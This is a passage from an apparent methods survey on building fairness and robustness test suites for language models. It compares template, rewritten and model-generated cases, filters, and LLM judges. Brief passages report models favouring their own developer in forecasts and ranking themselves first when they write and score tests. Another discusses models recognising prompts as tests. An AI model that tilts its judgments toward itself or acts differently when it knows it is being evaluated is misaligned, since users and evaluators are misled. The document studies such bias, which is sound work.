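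These results show that a bare template can miss a large bias, but Karvonen and Marks did not test whether the models recognised either version as a test. The company description may have changed the criteria the models applied to candidates. It may also have changed the overall acceptance rate, which limits how large the gap between groups can be. If half the candidates come from each group and a model accepts 98% overall, the gap cannot exceed four points (100% against 96%). At the opposite extreme, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the study's top-10% rule, and the researchers had to use an older model.

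Real job details do not always produce such large gaps. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed 14 models one candidate at a time, with the employer, title, location and date of a real job posting. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. The newer models in the earlier study also favoured Black names, but by larger margins. The reason for the smaller gaps is unclear, because the prompts in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* had no description of company culture and no top-10% rule, and most of the models were different.

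More detailed applications can also introduce differences unrelated to the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added names, pronouns, affiliations and short descriptions to 2,484 anonymous résumés. Five mostly older models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. But the male version of a candidate might be a "technical lead" and the female version a "people manager", which an employer could reasonably read as different experience. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions on 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of eight combinations of model and assigned role. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

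Template prompts can still expose biases in recent models, at least for attributes that bias tests seldom cover. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked for the probability that the AI bubble would burst, changing only the company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. Each prompt named only one company, so the model could not tell from the prompt that companies were being compared.

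*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) departs further from the test format by using benchmark questions to start conversations between several models. In 8 million transcripts, each model treated groups differently in ways that were consistent across benchmarks, whereas changing the wording of ordinary test questions could reverse a conclusion about fairness. Conversations between models are not real requests either, so users may not see the same behaviour.

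### Checks for a test builder

The simplest precaution is to put one case in each prompt and compare the answers afterwards. None of the five models identified a single application as a fairness test without being asked. If the real system ranks applicants side by side, the suite must too, and disguised sets are then the better choice. These sets need a control in which all the names come from one group and the tester randomly assigns them to imaginary groups. Any gap between the imaginary groups shows how much difference chance and the test design produce alone.

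A tester can check whether a model recognizes a prompt as a test by showing it the prompt in a new session and asking what the prompt is for, without suggesting answers. Asking the same question about real requests provides a baseline. If the model mentions testing much more often for the suite's prompts than for real requests, the tester can look for the cause, such as a remark about grading, and remove it. A low rate is reassuring but not conclusive, since a model may react to a prompt's format without being able to identify it.

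To measure the effect of realistic context, the tester runs a separate experiment with the same résumés and names under two conditions, once with the bare template and once with the instructions and background documents from the real system. The added text must be identical for every group. The tester reports the acceptance rate beside each gap between groups, because a rate near 0% or 100% leaves little room for a gap. Adding one element at a time, such as the company description before the selection rule, shows which ones change the results.

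Testers should plant disparities in the applications as well as in the results. For example, they could give one group two more years of relevant experience and check that the suite shows an advantage for that group. If it does not, the model may not be responding to the difference or the format may be masking it, and a finding of no bias would be weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

These comparisons need many cases. Gao and colleagues found that changing the name altered GPT-3.5's decision in 5.8% of pairs. At about that rate, a tester needs roughly 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points between names. Detecting a two-point change in that gap between the bare and realistic versions requires about 2,300 pairs of each version. Both figures assume independent pairs, so a suite that reuses a few résumés will need more.

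## Adding text written by language models

A language model can write hundreds of varied test cases in minutes, including the longer and messier messages that templates tend to miss, but the labels are less certain. A tester can choose one label for all the cases a template produces, whereas a generated case is labeled by what the tester asked for, which may not be what the model wrote. The tester needs some way to find the cases that don't match, and the systems built since 2022 differ mainly in who or what checks for them.

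### Continuing a list of examples

Yang and colleagues built TestAug around GPT-3, an early large language model. It works in four steps:

1. The prompt gives a description of the test, such as "A negative sentiment sentence with negated positive word", and three CheckList cases, such as "No one appreciates that airline." GPT-3 continues the list.
2. Two of the researchers judge 30 to 50 of the new cases for each test. If enough are valid (90% for sentiment and duplicate questions, 80% for inference), the test needs no filter.
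3. For the other tests, the researchers collect at least 100 valid and 100 invalid cases and train RoBERTa to tell them apart.
4. A program looks for words from the original cases in the new ones and turns them into placeholders. "No one appreciates that air traffic controller" becomes "No one {pos_verb} that air traffic controller".

For sentiment, TestAug produced 1,441 new templates from 29 original ones. In samples of 1,100 sentiment cases, TestAug's were clearly more varied than CheckList's, with a lower Self-BLEU (0.634 against 0.853) and 480 distinct dependency paths against 84. A dependency path is a chain of grammatical links between words. For inference, Self-BLEU differed only slightly, at 0.430 for TestAug and 0.454 for CheckList.

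The filter's accuracy was above 90% for sentiment and duplicate questions and above 80% for inference, apart from some inference capabilities that Yang and colleagues left for later work. A filter with this accuracy can't guarantee correct cases, though they write that it does. Suppose that 70 of 100 generated cases are valid and the filter correctly judges 90% of the valid cases and 90% of the invalid ones. It keeps 63 valid cases and 3 invalid ones, so about 5% of the result is wrong. If it judges 80% correctly, about 10% is wrong. Turning those cases into templates then multiplies the errors. Xing and colleagues found inconsistent labels among TestAug's cases when they reused them for AutoTestForge.

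To compare how many faults TestAug and CheckList expose, Yang and colleagues set aside a shared test set drawn from both suites, trained one copy of the model on the rest of each suite, and measured each copy's failure rate on the shared set. They used this "patched failure rate" because a suite with a lower raw failure rate but far more cases may expose more faults. A lower patched failure rate means that training on the suite corrected more of the model's mistakes. The table gives average patched failure rates over five runs, in per cent.

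| Model and task | No extra training | CheckList | TestAug | TestAug without expanded templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 33.9 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 14.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ALBERT, sentiment | 32.6 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| BERT, duplicate questions | 36.0 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ALBERT, duplicate questions | 38.1 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

TestAug's advantage is large for duplicate questions, but for sentiment it is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 10 points for ALBERT. In four of seven comparisons, the model did better without the cases added by template expansion, whereas leaving out GPT-3's own sentences helped in only one. The new sentences seem to matter more than the number of fillers.

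The patched failure rate can also hide labelling mistakes. If GPT-3's cases share a mistake, the copy trained on them learns it, and its wrong answers then score as correct on the shared test set. The measure also favours whichever suite supplies more of the shared set, since only the copy trained on that suite has seen sentences in that style.

### Applying rules to labelled sentences

ALiCT, which Lee, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Automated Testing Linguistic Capabilities of NLP Models*, starts from sentences that people have already labelled. Each capability has a formal rule that selects some of these sentences, such as all negative sentences in a set of film reviews, and adds fixed words to them. For example, putting "I thought that" before a negative sentence and "but it wasn't" after it should make the opinion positive or neutral. A parser then finds places where the grammar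 allows another word, and BERT suggests one, so "Or both." can become "Or both ways." ALiCT accepts the word only if it has the right part of speech, a sentiment dictionary lists it as neutral, and the sentence still satisfies the rule.

The sentiment cases are much more varied than CheckList's. Self-BLEU for 1,000 cases was 0.52, compared with 0.99 for CheckList, and 10,000 cases contained 2,722 distinct grammar rules, compared with 123. Nearly all of the gain comes from the film reviews, while BERT's extra words lowered Self-BLEU by less than 0.02.

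Lee and colleagues also report that ALiCT found more failures than CheckList or HateCheck in 22 of 25 capabilities. That count is not very informative, because ALiCT's suites are usually far bigger. On opinions that changed over time, BERT failed 99,312 of ALiCT's cases and 1,680 of CheckList's, but the failure rates were 23.7% and 21.0%.

Some of the answers counted as failures are also likely to be correct. Graduate students outside the project labelled 384 randomly chosen original sentences for sentiment and 382 for hate speech. They agreed with ALiCT's label on 86.2% of the sentiment sentences and 81.4% of the hate speech sentences, and agreement on the versions with added words was nearly the same. Unless the students were often wrong, a model that made no mistakes would therefore appear to fail about one sentiment case in seven. Lee and colleagues trace 30 of the 53 disagreements about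 sentiment to the original film reviews, in which "The movie is so thoughtlessly assembled" is labelled "positive". Ten more sentences were too long to judge easily, and four were ungrammatical.

One of the rules is itself faulty. It is meant to produce hateful sentences by negating positive statements, like HateCheck's "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter". But the rule puts "I do not think that" before any sentence without hate and labels the result hateful, so "I do not think that the shop opens on Sundays" would count as hate speech. The rule generated 260,266 cases, and a detector based on BERT was marked as failing 222,574 of them. Someone still has to read the generated cases, because a formal specification guarantees only that they follow the rule.

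### Checking one model's text with another

Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HATECHECK*, asked GPT-3.5 for new messages covering 24 of HateCheck's functionalities, 40 for each combination of functionality and target group. An inference model then checked each message against short statements. A harmless message that negates a hateful one, such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", passed only if the model classified it as containing a negation and, after a program deleted the negation, classified the remaining text as hate speech. Of 5,874 messages, 4,731 passed.

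Three crowd workers checked each of the 951 messages that concerned trans people or no protected group. An expert separately judged whether each message fitted its functionality.

| Messages | Hateful or harmless as intended | Fits the functionality (crowd) | Fits the functionality (expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 91.5% | 76.8% | 83.3% |
| After the filter | 92.7% | 78.6% | 88.6% |

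The crowd's verdict on functionality is nearly worthless, since its Fleiss' kappa was 0.05. The agreement on hatefulness was much better, at 0.63.

The filter did little to improve the labels. It rejected 207 of the 951 messages. Judging by the percentages, only about 26 of those had the wrong label and about 74 the wrong functionality, so at least half had neither fault. Crowd workers still rejected the labels of 7.3% of the messages it kept. Crowd workers also rejected a similar share of the hand-written cases in Multilingual HateCheck, so some of these rejections may be mistakes. Others are clearly justified, such as the rejection of a message that calls for all heterosexuals to be "eradicated from society" but was labelled harmless because it was supposed to attack an unprotected group.

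The generated messages exposed a weakness in HateBERT, a hate speech detector, which did worse on them than on HateCheck in 10 of the 13 hateful functionalities. GPT-3.5 tends to write hate without slurs. For example, HateBERT did not flag a message that told women to look for a husband instead of a career. On harmless functionalities, HateCheck's templates were usually harder.

GPT-3.5 did worst on words with two senses. When asked to use a harmless word that resembles a slur against trans people, it wrote "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!" It also had trouble with slurs that a group has reclaimed. Jin and colleagues conclude that people may have to write these cases, because filtering doesn't help when most of the output is bad.

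### Rewriting real comments

A model can also edit text that people wrote. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) gave Google's dialogue model LaMDA harmless online comments with an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". LaMDA changed a comment about headscarves and Muslim women into one about yarmulkes and Jewish men, while swapping words from a list would probably have left the headscarves in place.

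LaMDA wrote up to 16 versions of each comment. The researchers selected the best one automatically, using similarity scores and a classifier to detect remaining references to the group. Three of the researchers then rated the results without knowing which method had produced them. A good rewrite had to be fluent, drop every reference to the group, deserve the same label and stay reasonably close in meaning.

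| Topic of the comment | Good rewrites, LaMDA | Good rewrites, word substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Islam | 62.3% | 84.5% |
| Judaism | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Lesbian, gay, bisexual and queer people | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Transgender people | 36.4% | 35.0% |

Word substitution did better on Islam and about equally well elsewhere, though the last three figures for substitution are based on only 20 comments each. Deleting the group words worked for 33.0% of the comments about Islam. As with GPT-HateCheck, the automatic selection rejected usable text. Of 200 comments whose chosen rewrite failed, 105 had a plausible version further down the list, and using those versions would have raised LaMDA's overall success rate to 75%.

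Fryer and colleagues then ran the good pairs about Islam through Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier. The score fell by 0.15 on average with LaMDA's rewrites and by 0.08 with substitution. They suggest that generated pairs may reveal more, but the two methods also measure different things. Substitution always replaced Islam with Christianity, while LaMDA often removed religion altogether. If the classifier treats any mention of religion as slightly toxic, only LaMDA's pairs will show it. The tester still needs substitution to learn whether the classifier treats Muslims worse than Christians. Fryer and colleagues advise using generated pairs alongside other data and having people review at least some of the pairs.

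### Letting classifiers vote

In AutoTestForge, a large language model writes the templates and the filler lists too. CheckList expands them, RoBERTa replaces some further words, and five existing classifiers vote on each case:

- If all five give the expected answer, the case is too easy and AutoTestForge drops it.
- If three or four do, it keeps the case.
- If two or fewer do, GPT-3.5 rewrites the case.

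AutoTestForge then adds synonyms, identity terms, typos and deliberate attacks, and holds a final vote, which again drops only the cases that all five get right. Xing and colleagues report average failure rates of 30.9% for sentiment and 34.6% for judging whether two texts mean the same, compared with 16.0% and 17.8% for CheckList.

These figures can't be compared, because AutoTestForge has removed the cases that models pass, and for each task two of the four tested models were also among the five voters. If each voter is wrong on 10% of correctly labelled cases, independently of the others, all five are right on 59% of them, and the vote removes those cases. Every case that a voter gets wrong stays in the suite, so each voter now fails 10 of every 41 remaining cases, or 24%, though the model hasn't changed.

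The final vote also keeps cases with wrong labels, because good classifiers disagree with a wrong label and the vote keeps every case on which at least one classifier disagrees. Such cases can arise when a word is replaced with a related one. Xing and colleagues give the example of "delicious food" becoming "acceptable food", which expresses a weaker opinion. With human-written sentiment templates, GPT-4o failed 2.2% of the cases from plain expansion and 37.4% after the full procedure. Typos and attacks account for part of that increase, and wrong labels may too, but the published checks do not separate their effects. A classifier of text quality rated 0.7% of the model-written cases as poor before the procedure and 31.9% after it.

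Xing and colleagues also found that, after the full procedure, human-written templates exposed more sentiment failures in large language models (35.3%) than model-written ones did (20.5%). They suggest that models write the kind of sentences that other models already handle well.

### Templates whose gaps a model fills

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models make the errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The part of each template needed to test for the error stays fixed, and a language model writes the rest.

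The researchers wrote two versions of each template. In the anchoring test, both versions describe a manager who must allocate a resource and ask what percentage to allocate, but only one first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than a randomly generated percentage, such as 87%. Instead of a list of fillers, each gap has an instruction, such as to describe an allocation task without using any numbers. GPT-4o fills the gaps in one version to suit one of 200 business scenarios, and a program copies the same words into the other version.

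With 30 biases, 200 scenarios and five cases for each combination, the suite has 30,000 cases. Its Self-BLEU is 0.72, against 0.96 for two earlier suites on the same subject. Malberg and colleagues read 300 cases and found three with flaws that could affect the test, so the share of flawed cases in the full suite is probably below 3%. For seven biases, a program could check directly whether GPT-4o had followed the instructions, for example by looking for stray digits, which might themselves act as anchors. GPT-4o followed them every time for four of these biases and between 96.7% and 99.6% of the time for the other three. The researchers did not ask a language model to judge correctness because they considered such judges too inconsistent.

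The low error rate comes from the design as much as from GPT-4o. The test compares two answers, and a person wrote the sentence that should not change the answer. A clumsy description of the manager's task affects both versions alike.

*BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model much more freedom. The tester supplies only a type of bias and the groups to compare. The model then lists stereotypes about each group, writes sentences based on them, swaps the group and produces variants with other words or grammar. Between 78% and 93% of the sentences were positive, so a later prompt also asks for negative versions. If the swap leaves a sentence unchanged, the sentence never mentioned the group, and the tester can discard it automatically.

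That filter catches missing groups but not swaps that change the meaning. Kardkovács and colleagues criticise an older dataset for a sentence that links Asian people with slanted eyes, because the sentence makes no sense when the group is changed to White people. But their own model listed "slanted eyes" among its terms for Asian people, so it could produce the same fault. The prompt for new wording includes an instruction to leave the group unchanged, yet in one published example "The Asian engineer" became "The Eastern technician".

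### Whether the checker shares the writer's errors

An automatic check catches the writer's mistakes only if the checker doesn't make the same ones. Suppose a model writes "I can't help but love the food" as an example of a negative sentence. A checker that also takes "can't" for a negation will approve it.

Current models share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges from five small open models, using two prompts with each, and had them choose the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21. By the formula for cases that share a template, the ten judges give as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time.

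The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, so a checker from a different tier adds more independent evidence, but it also makes more mistakes. A vote among the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a vote among six leading models and five small ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that accurate models, and models from the same developer, are more likely to err together. Even a different type of checker may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model.

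This problem can also affect TestAug, though less obviously, because its filter is a version of RoBERTa, one of the models it tests. If both get the same valid sentence wrong, the filter may discard it, and the suite will not reveal the fault. A tester should therefore have people read a sample of the rejected cases as well as the accepted ones. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find which mistakes the judges share.

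The model that writes a suite may also have an advantage on it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* that when models wrote translation tests and scored the results, each ranked itself first. Writing the tests and judging the answers both contributed to this bias, and more varied source texts removed only part of it. *Silencer* (2025) measures the bias with separate terms for the model that writes the questions and the model that supplies the labels. A tester comparing several models should not use any of them to write the questions or supply the labels.

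### Which kind of text to use

The choice between fixed templates and model-written text depends mainly on what determines the label. Fixed templates are best when one word or one contrast determines it, as with negation, a change of name on the same résumé, or arithmetic with a formula for the answer. They are also the safest choice for comparing two good models. If 7% of a suite's labels are wrong, a flawless model fails 7% of the suite, and a difference between failure rates of 5% and 8% could come from the labels alone.

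Edited real text is useful for testing how a system handles the messages it actually receives. People wrote the originals, so length, topics and mistakes are realistic, and if the originals have trusted labels, only the edit needs checking. Word substitution is enough when the group appears in a few explicit words, but a language model is worth using when references to the group are indirect or several words must change together. Someone has to read every pair that will count as evidence of bias, because one missed reference to the original group can invalidate the comparison.

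Generated text is useful when a tester has no real messages, or when one author's templates no longer reveal new kinds of failure. It works well for finding faults, because a reader can confirm each one by looking at the case, but it is much less suited to measuring how common faults are unless people have checked the labels. A tester who has time to read 500 cases is better off generating 500 and reading them all than generating 50,000 and trusting a filter. When a test needs both variety and reliable labels, the tester can write the sentence that determines the label by hand and have a model write the setting, as Malberg and colleagues did.
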